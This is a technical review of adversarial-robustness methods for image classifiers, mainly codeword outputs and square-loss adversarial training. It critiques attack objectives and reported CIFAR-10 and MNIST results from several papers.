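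Saito and Roy replaced the outputs with distances to the codewords. For a target class with codeword $c_t$, their modified attack adds to the squared size of the perturbation a constant times

$$\max\Big(\|z-c_t\|-\min_{i\neq t}\|z-c_i\|,\;0\Big).$$

This term is zero when the target codeword is the nearest one. Overshooting the right codeword doesn't help the attacker, because it leaves the target codeword farther away than the right one. The difference has the same sign as the difference of squared distances that Pang and colleagues used, but it isn't linear in the output.

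The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack, run with an initial constant of 0.1, produced the target label. Both attacks succeeded on every image against the cross-entropy network.

| Dataset | Original attack | Modified attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.8 | 85.9 |
| MNIST | 0.6 | 71.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 58.3 | 79.8 |

Saito and Roy conclude that the codeword network is still more robust than the cross-entropy network, because the modified attack doesn't always succeed. But the attack has no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it is always allowed to turn the input into an image of the target class. A failure therefore means that the search stopped too early or followed a bad gradient. Saito and Roy don't report the average size of the successful perturbations, which would be a better measure of robustness. They do observe that the changes are much less visible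 than those made by the earlier attacks.

The formula may also contain a mismatch. Saito and Roy describe $z$ as the logits, which normally means the values before the final activation, but the classifier compares codewords with the values after tanh. With a single output and codewords 0.2 and 0.9, a logit of 0.6 is closer to 0.9, but tanh turns it into 0.54, which is closer to 0.2. An attack that measured distance before tanh could therefore stop at 0.6 without having changed the classifier's prediction. If the released attack did this, fixing it might raise the success rate further.

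As separate evidence, Saito and Roy computed Lipschitz bounds, which limit how much a layer's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. The bounds for the convolutional layers were up to three times smaller in the softmax network trained with square loss than in the one trained with cross-entropy. Smaller bounds can indicate robustness, but halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of a later one changes both layers' bounds and can leave the network's function unchanged. Robustness depends on how far the output can move compared with its distance from the decision boundary, which the bounds for individual layers don't measure.

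### Codewords with 2,000 coordinates

Kim, Bargal and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-way Encoding for Robustness*, use even longer codewords and no tanh. For each class, they draw a random vector with 2,000 coordinates, make it perpendicular to the earlier vectors by subtracting its components along them, and scale it to length 1,000. They train the network, which has 2,000 linear outputs, with squared error, and it predicts the class whose codeword is nearest to its output.

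Ten perpendicular codewords of equal length have the same geometry as ten one-hot codes, apart from rotation and scale. The nearest boundary is at a squared distance of 500,000 from a codeword, while doubling the output moves it a squared distance of 1,000,000 without changing the label. The output can overshoot the codeword by any amount, and movement in 1,991 of the 2,000 independent output directions has no effect on the label.

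Kim and colleagues argue that this design makes harmful directions hard to find. With cross-entropy and one-hot codes, the label alone determines the gradient's sign for every output, so two networks with different weights have the same pattern of signs in their last layer. With squared error, the signs also depend on the outputs. There are $2^{2000}$ possible patterns, and only a small fraction would move the output towards a wrong class.

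The argument partly holds against attackers who can't see the network's weights. They have to build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer. Kim and colleagues trained pairs of MNIST networks from different random starts and compared the signs of their input gradients. The correlation was 0.35 for networks with one-hot codes and cross-entropy but only 0.08 for networks with long codewords. When gradients differ this much, an attack built on one network is less likely to work on another.

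Adding outputs doesn't protect the network against an attacker who knows the weights and can compute a direction instead of guessing one. The number of sign patterns matters only when the attack objective is square loss. If the attacker instead uses the difference of squared distances between the right codeword and a wrong one, the gradient with respect to the outputs is always proportional to the difference between the two codewords. For each true class there are only nine such directions to try, however many outputs the network has.

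### Single-step attacks on MNIST

Kim and colleagues first tested two small architectures, A and C, without adversarial training. They attacked each network with FGSM at ε = 0.2, using its own gradient and then the gradients of the other three networks. The table shows the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly.

| Network | Own gradient | Average over the other three |
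|---|---|---|
| A, one-hot, cross-entropy | 34.9 | 82.0 |
| A, codewords, square loss | 54.9 | 88.0 |
| C, one-hot, cross-entropy | 22.5 | 69.0 |
| C, codewords, square loss | 70.5 | 92.6 |

Longer codewords usually gave higher accuracy. With ten outputs, accuracy was 18.1% under the white-box attack and 45.4% under the transfer attack. With 2,000 outputs, the figures were 54.9% and 83.6%. With 3,000, they fell to 45.3% and 82.9%.

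How to interpret the white-box figures depends on which objective FGSM maximised, and the paper is unclear about this. It defines FGSM with the training loss, but also says that white-box attacks use a difference of losses. If FGSM maximised the training loss, the extra outputs may only have added harmless directions. If it maximised the difference, these directions did not affect the objective, and the gain may reflect a larger distance to the boundary or more curvature than a single step can handle. Running the attack for more steps with the difference objective would help to separate these explanations.

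The number of sign patterns can't be the whole explanation even for transfer attacks. A network with ten one-hot outputs and square loss has 1,024 possible patterns, whereas cross-entropy has only one for each class. Yet in architecture A this network kept only 43.4% accuracy under a transfer attack from a cross-entropy network, compared with 88.7% for the network with 2,000 outputs. A network with random codewords and a softmax kept 48.7%. The large gain appeared only when Kim and colleagues combined square loss with a long code.

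### The white-box test with a better objective

For their main tests, Kim and colleagues combined the codewords with adversarial training and attacked the network by minimising

$$\min_{j\neq y}\|f(x)-v_j\|^2-\|f(x)-v_y\|^2,$$

with a lower limit that stops the attack from pursuing more confidence than it needs. (Their mean-squared error divides both terms by the number of outputs, which changes only the scale.) Pang and colleagues used the same difference in their Carlini–Wagner attack, and neither overshoot nor harmless directions can distort it.

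The next table compares their network with the publicly released networks from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which use one-hot codes, cross-entropy and adversarial training. The perturbation limit ε was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and network | Clean | PGD, 1,000 steps | PGD, 5,000 steps, 50 restarts | Attack without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
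| MNIST, one-hot | 98.4 | 92.2 | 89.6 | 35.4 |
| MNIST, codewords | 99.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-10, one-hot | 87.3 | 45.3 | 44.9 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-10, codewords | 89.4 | 53.1 | 52.4 | 56.9 |

The attack without gradients looks much stronger on MNIST only because it limits Euclidean distance and may leave the maximum-norm ball.

The CIFAR-10 result is lower than the 83.9% that Saito and Roy obtained, but it is more credible because the objective is consistent, the attack had many chances to succeed, and the white-box attack was stronger than the one without gradients. However, the comparison network already kept 44.9%, and the codeword network's advantage is 7.5 points, so most of the robustness probably comes from adversarial training.

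Kim and colleagues also varied ε to check for masked gradients. Accuracy fell as ε grew and reached 0% when ε was unlimited, which rules out a complete failure like that of the original Carlini–Wagner attack on Saito and Roy's network. The results at intermediate values of ε are less reassuring.

| ε (out of 255) | Images still classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9 |
| 4 | 66.7 |
| 6 | 55.8 |
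| 10 | 53.0 |
| 12 | 50.4 |
| 14 | 48.1 |
| 18 | 29.7 |
| 20 | 27 |
| no limit | 0 |

Accuracy drops by 23 points between perturbation sizes of 2/255 and 6/255, by less than 8 points between 6/255 and 14/255, and by 18 points between 14/255 and 18/255. The reported 8/255 falls in the flatter middle range. Perhaps few images have their nearest adversarial example in that range. PGD may also get stuck there, because its objective follows whichever wrong codeword is currently nearest and can lead it towards a class it can't reach. Running a separate attack for each of the nine wrong classes would be a good way to test whether this happens.

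Kim and colleagues offer another explanation for the white-box gain. They plotted how each network responds as an image moves in its gradient direction. The one-hot network's response was close to linear, while the codeword network's was curved for correctly classified images and closer to linear for misclassified ones. They argue that this curvature makes gradient attacks harder.

However, the plot for the one-hot network shows the true class's output, while the plot for the codeword network shows the squared distance to the target. If a network's output moves in a straight line, its squared distance to the target follows a parabola, which is flat near the target and looks straighter farther away. Correctly classified images tend to start near their targets and misclassified ones far from them. The same contrast would therefore appear even if both networks were equally linear.

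### Error-correcting codes and a numerical fault

A third codeword defence failed for a reason unrelated to overshoot. Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, use codewords of −1s and 1s, any two of which differ in half their positions. Several networks each produce part of the codeword, so an attacker has to change many outputs in different networks at once. With 32 outputs, this defence appeared to keep 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at ε = 0.031.

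PGD maximised cross-entropy here, but Tramèr and colleagues found that the code computed it through an unstable chain of operations. It applied an S-shaped function to the outputs, then a logarithm, softmax and another logarithm. Rounding errors in such a chain can destroy the gradient. Removing the S-shaped function and the first logarithm, and switching to a margin objective, reduced accuracy under attack to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class with five restarts, and counting a success at any step, reduced it to below 5%.

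On MNIST, Verma and Swami plotted accuracy against ε and took its rapid fall at large ε as crucial evidence that their gradients were sound. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve, because accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey without using gradients. The classifier must give the grey image a single label, which is wrong for the other nine digits, so robust accuracy can't be much above 10%.

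*Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (Zhang, Tondi and colleagues, 2020) presents a targeted attack on these networks. The attack concentrates on the output that agrees least with the target codeword. Once an output passes a chosen threshold on the correct side, pushing it further no longer improves the attack's objective. On 300 CIFAR-10 images, the attack produced the randomly chosen target label 98.6% of the time, with a typical change of about 3 brightness levels out of 255.

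Their results also show why a success rate below 100% is weak evidence of robustness when perturbations have no size limit. A Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to codewords succeeded on 62.3% of the images with 500 iterations and five rounds of searching for the best constant. With 2,000 iterations, ten rounds and a larger starting constant, it succeeded on 92.6%. Saito and Roy used 1,000 iterations and five rounds in their modified attack, so a longer search might have brought its success rate much closer to 100%.

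Codewords may still offer some real protection when independent networks produce the outputs. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, trained a separate network for each of 16 outputs, with hinge loss. This ensemble kept 26.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest of their maximum-norm attacks at ε = 0.031. Accuracy was 1.4% when groups of four outputs shared most of their layers, and less than 1% for an ensemble of 16 ordinary classifiers. Later work, such as *Contrastive ECOC* (2025), proposes learning the codes.

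Philippon and Gagné's tests also show that removing an operation suspected of hindering an attack can make the attack weaker. In an ensemble with 32 outputs that shared layers in groups of four, PGD on cross-entropy left 18.0% accuracy. After they removed tanh from the attacked model, the same attack left 40.0%. With a margin objective, accuracy was 3.3% with tanh and 3.6% without it. This is probably because, without tanh, the class scores can grow very large, which makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish but leaves the margin's gradient intact.

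## Adversarial training with squared error

Most of the robustness of Kim and colleagues' codeword network probably came from adversarial training. Adversarial training runs an attack at every step, so the attack objective affects the network itself as well as the measurement of its robustness. If the attack maximises square loss, some of the inputs it produces push the network's outputs past their targets, which raises the loss without bringing the network closer to misclassifying the input.

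A single update of the two-class linear classifier shows how this can reduce robustness. The weights are (2, −1), the input (0.8, 0.5) has margin 1.1, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.5. Maximising square loss moves the input to (1.3, 0), where the output is 2.6, and training then lowers that output towards 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are (1.58, −1). The change per coordinate required to flip the original input's label falls from 0.37 to 0.30. If the attack had instead produced the misclassified input (0.3, 1.0), the same update rule would have given weights of (2.08, −0.72) and raised the required change to 0.47.

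### What minimising the worst-case loss does

Training takes many steps, so a bad first step need not lead to a bad result. For a linear classifier, the worst-case square loss expands to

$$\big(|1-m|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2=(1-m)^2+2\varepsilon\|w\|_*\,|1-m|+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary square loss. The other two penalise $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, the largest change in the output the attacker can cause. They penalise this change equally whether it would help or harm the classifier, so training shrinks the weights.

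Shrinking the weights does not by itself make a classifier robust. Halving the weights and the bias halves both the margin and the amount by which the attacker can change it, so the boundary stays where it was. But square loss keeps the margin $m$ close to 1, and the distance to the boundary is $m/\|w\|_*$, so smaller weights with the same margin increase the distance. If (0.8, 0.5) is the only training input, full training more than repairs the damage from the first step. Minimising the worst-case loss leads to weights of (1.25, 0), which give a margin of 1 and a distance of 0.8, the largest possible for this input without a bias term.

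Adversarial training with square loss also has a more general guarantee. With two classes, every misclassified output has a square loss of at least 1, so a ball whose highest loss is below 1 contains no misclassified input. The share of inputs with an adversarial example is therefore at most the average worst-case loss, or 1.8 times that average for ten classes with simplex codes. This bound holds for any network, but only if the attack finds the true maximum. In the earlier example with limited brightness, FGSM stopped at a loss of 1 even though a misclassified input had a loss of 1.96.

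Pang and colleagues give two further arguments for squared error. First, its gradient grows with the distance from the target, so training concentrates on outliers, and adversarial examples behave like outliers. Second, if training includes both a clean input $x$ and its attacked version $x^*$, the sum of their losses limits how far apart their features can be:

$$\|z(x)-\mu_y\|^2+\|z(x^*)-\mu_y\|^2\;\ge\;\tfrac12\|z(x)-z(x^*)\|^2 .$$

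Another method, adversarial logit pairing, adds the squared distance on the right as a separate penalty. Both arguments are sound but incomplete, because neither distinguishes harmful from harmless movement. An output that has far overshot its target is also an outlier, and squared error gives it just as much weight.

Penalising harmless movement can move the decision boundary to the wrong place. In the earlier example, the input −1 has label −1, and the inputs 1 and 10 have label +1. An attacker can now move each input by up to 0.5. All three are safe if the boundary lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the classifier predicts +1 to its right. Adding a fourth input at 4 with label +1 does not change this range. The table shows where the boundary lies when training minimises each loss exactly.

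| Training loss | Boundary with −1, 1, 10 | Boundary with −1, 1, 4, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary square loss | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Worst-case square loss | 0.42 | −1.13 |
| Worst-case one-sided square | between −0.5 and 0.5 | between −0.5 and 0.5 |

With three inputs, adversarial training moves the boundary into the safe range, as intended. With four, ordinary training already gives a robust classifier, but adversarial training gives one that misclassifies the input at −1 even without an attack. The penalty reduces the slope from 0.130 to 0.108, which pulls all the outputs closer to the average label. That average is 0.5 because three of the four labels are +1, so the output at −1 rises to slightly above zero.

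The one-sided square is zero for margins above 1, so it doesn't penalise the inputs at 4 and 10 for being far from the boundary. Its worst-case value can reach zero on both datasets, and only a boundary in the safe range achieves that.

### Three points on a ResNet-18

Hu and colleagues trained on images made with the angle attack, which ignores the length of the output vector, instead of the default attack. They used square loss on simplex codes and compared the result with standard adversarial training on cross-entropy. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255.

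| Training loss | Attack steps in training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3 | 86.87 | 37.08 |
| Square | 3 | 87.31 | 40.46 |
| Cross-entropy | 7 | 84.50 | 41.88 |
| Square | 7 | 84.52 | 44.76 |

Square loss led cross-entropy by 3.4 points with three attack steps and by 2.9 with seven, without lowering clean accuracy. AutoAttack had reduced both kinds of network to zero accuracy at this ε when they were trained only on ordinary images, so adversarial training accounts for most of the robustness. Taking seven steps instead of three helped more than changing the loss, adding 4.8 points for cross-entropy and 4.3 for square loss, but it lowered clean accuracy by more than two points.

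This is better evidence for square loss than the PGD results on ordinarily trained networks, because AutoAttack combines four different attacks, none of which maximises square loss, and each network was trained against a reasonable attack. But the two networks differed in both loss and training attack, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. The angle attack may have produced more useful training images than the attack on cross-entropy, and a cross-entropy network might have benefited from it too. Training both networks with the same attack on the margin would separate the two effects. Training a square-loss network on inputs that maximise square loss would show how much the angle attack contributed.

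The table also has no standard deviations, unlike the results for ordinary training, which were averages over five runs. Small differences in procedure can change accuracy by similar amounts. In experiments by Robey and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on cross-entropy kept 43.6% accuracy under their attack at its best checkpoint and 40.2% at the end of training. That 3.4-point difference, due only to when training stopped, is as large as the larger of Hu and colleagues' two gains.

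### Adversarially trained Max-Mahalanobis networks

Pang and colleagues also combined their MMC loss with adversarial training. They generated the training images with ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, using untargeted attacks for some networks and targeted attacks for others. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD.

| Training attack and loss | Clean | Untargeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
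|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, cross-entropy | 80.9 | 53.9 | 69.4 | 21.5 | 38.5 |
| Untargeted, MMC | 81.8 | 55.0 | 70.1 | 27.7 | 39.9 |
| Targeted, cross-entropy | 83.7 | 47.8 | 69.8 | 16.0 | 31.2 |
| Targeted, MMC | 83.0 | 53.5 | 67.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |

With untargeted training, the MMC network leads the cross-entropy network by only 1.1 points under the untargeted attack at 8/255. That attack maximised the squared distance to the right centre, so it could have missed far more than 1.1% of the images by overshooting. The accuracy measured for the cross-entropy network is probably too high as well. In Croce and Hein's tests, attacks on cross-entropy left accuracy several points higher on average than attacks on score differences did. A difference of 1.1 points between two such loose bounds is weak evidence of which network is more robust.

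The most impressive result in the table is also the least believable. After targeted training, the MMC network keeps 45.1% accuracy under an untargeted attack at 16/255, twice the perturbation size it trained on, while the cross-entropy network keeps 16.0%. But an attack aimed at a single wrong class lowers the MMC network's accuracy slightly further, to 44.7%. The untargeted attack should be stronger because any wrong label counts, and on the cross-entropy network it is much stronger. On the MMC network, it must have missed successful perturbations for at least 0.4% of the images, and the unusual pattern suggests that it missed them for many more.

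The Carlini–Wagner attack gives a more reliable comparison, because its objective is the difference between two squared distances, which overshoot can't raise. The average length of the smallest perturbation that changed the label was 0.68 for cross-entropy and 0.73 for MMC after untargeted training, and 0.63 and 0.85 after targeted training. Accuracy under random noise was also 1.3 to 1.4 points higher with MMC. These results suggest a real but modest benefit, at least after untargeted training. But they cover only Euclidean perturbations and random noise, so they can't confirm the accuracy figures for the maximum norm.

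### Why no convex loss is calibrated

A separate theoretical objection applies to both square loss and cross-entropy. Bao and colleagues (2020) prove it for linear classifiers with no bias and weights of Euclidean length 1, on inputs of length at most 1. They count a prediction as a robust error if its margin is at most γ, the attacker's budget. A later corrigendum adjusts the proof but leaves the result unchanged.

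A loss is calibrated if, at every input, bringing its expected value close enough to the minimum also brings the expected robust error close to its minimum. Bao and colleagues show that no convex function of the margin has this property. The proof considers an input that has either label with probability ½. If the classifier outputs $a$, the expected square loss is

$$\tfrac12(1-a)^2+\tfrac12(1+a)^2=1+a^2 ,$$

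which is lowest at $a=0$. An output of 0 lies on the decision boundary, so an attacker can cause an error whichever label is correct, and the expected robust error is 1. Any output larger than γ in absolute value would reduce it to ½. Square loss is therefore lowest exactly where the robust error is highest. The same happens with every convex loss $\phi$, because $\phi(a)+\phi(-a)$ is convex and symmetric, and such a function always has a minimum at zero.

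The weights in this result have length 1 and the inputs are no longer than 1, so the margin can't exceed 1 and overshoot can't cause the failure. Adversarial training has the same problem. The worst-case square loss in this setting is $(1-m+\gamma)^2$, as long as the whole ball lies within the input space. This loss is still convex in the margin, and Bao and colleagues list it among their examples of losses that are not calibrated. Hinge and logistic loss fail too, so the theorem is not a reason to replace square loss with cross-entropy.

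The theorem also depends on inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely. Bao and colleagues prove that hinge loss is calibrated if the two label probabilities always differ by at least some fixed amount. Logistic loss is calibrated if the difference exceeds $\tanh(\gamma/2)$, which is about 0.05 for γ = 0.1. A similar calculation works for square loss, whose best output equals the difference between the probabilities and so is outside the attacker's reach once that difference exceeds γ. With γ = 0.1, only inputs with label probabilities between 45% and 55% are a problem. These should be rare in the standard image datasets, whose labels Pang and colleagues describe as clean and reliable.

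For noisier data, Bao and colleagues propose nonconvex losses, including a clipped square loss, $\min(1,\max(0,1-m)^2)$. At an input with evenly split labels, its expected value is 1 for an output of 0 and about 0.63 for an output of 0.5, so minimising it moves the output away from the boundary. But the loss equals 1 for every wrong prediction, so its gradient there is zero and those inputs don't contribute to training.

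Their experiments suggest that convexity matters less in practice than the theorem might imply. They trained linear classifiers to tell the digit 0 from each of the other nine digits and measured robust error at γ = 0.1. Logistic loss did badly, with errors of 26% to 32%. But hinge loss, which is also convex, came within 1.3 percentage points of the non-convex ramp loss on seven of the nine pairs, and was slightly better on two of them. They did not include square loss in this comparison.

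Minimising a calibrated loss over a whole dataset does not always minimise the robust error, because a restricted set of classifiers may not contain one that is good at every input at once. Bao and colleagues stated otherwise in their original paper, but withdrew the claim after Awasthi and colleagues found a counterexample.

### One objective for the attack, another for training

An attacker who maximises the training loss may cause no errors, so Robey and colleagues give the attacker and the trainer different objectives. Each training step of their method, BETA-AT, first runs their BETA attack. For each wrong class, the attack finds a perturbation that maximises that class's lead over the true class, then it keeps the perturbation that gives the largest lead. The training step then updates the model to reduce cross-entropy on the perturbed input.

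They argue that training on inputs that maximise the loss does not guarantee any improvement in robustness. The worked update at the start of this section, for example, made the classifier less robust. But for both square loss and cross-entropy, a low enough worst-case loss does guarantee robustness if the attack finds the true maximum. In practice, training may not reach such a low loss, and PGD may not find the maximum.

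Robey and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255. They attacked each network with FGSM, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, APGD and their own attack. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks, since this is the tightest upper bound they provide on accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

| Training attack | Clean, best checkpoint | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, last checkpoint |
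|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy, 10 steps | 83.7 | 43.6 | 39.5 |
| Margin, 5 steps per class | 87.0 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| Margin, 10 steps per class | 85.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| Margin, 20 steps per class | 82.1 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

At the best checkpoint, training on margin attacks with ten steps gives a lead of only 0.7 points. The larger difference appears later in training. With PGD on cross-entropy, accuracy under attack peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls by four points, a pattern known as robust overfitting. With the margin attack, accuracy hardly changes. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong attack objective. Their experiment doesn't fully establish this, because their method also runs nine attacks of ten steps on every image. That makes 90 attack steps, compared with ten for ordinary PGD training, and the extra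 steps may also affect overfitting.

They used cross-entropy as the training loss throughout, but the same scheme works with square loss. For codes of equal length, the attack would maximise

$$\max_{j\ne y}\; f(x+\delta)^\top(v_j-v_y),$$

and training would then minimise $\|f(x+\delta)-v_y\|^2$ at the perturbed input. If the attack is exact, it finds a misclassified input whenever one exists, so the average loss still limits the share of vulnerable inputs. This limit is at least as tight as the earlier one, because the loss at the attacked input can't exceed the highest loss in the ball.

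Changing only the attack solves part of the problem. On the four inputs −1, 1, 4 and 10, a margin attack moves each input 0.5 towards the boundary, to −0.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 9.5. Fitting these by least squares puts the boundary at −0.80, compared with −1.13 when the attack maximises square loss, and the classifier now gets all four original inputs right. But the input at −1 is still only 0.2 from the boundary, well within the attacker's reach of 0.5. This is because the training loss still penalises the distant inputs for being too far on the correct side. Combining the margin attack with the one-sided square removes that penalty, and training can then reach zero loss with a boundary in the safe range.
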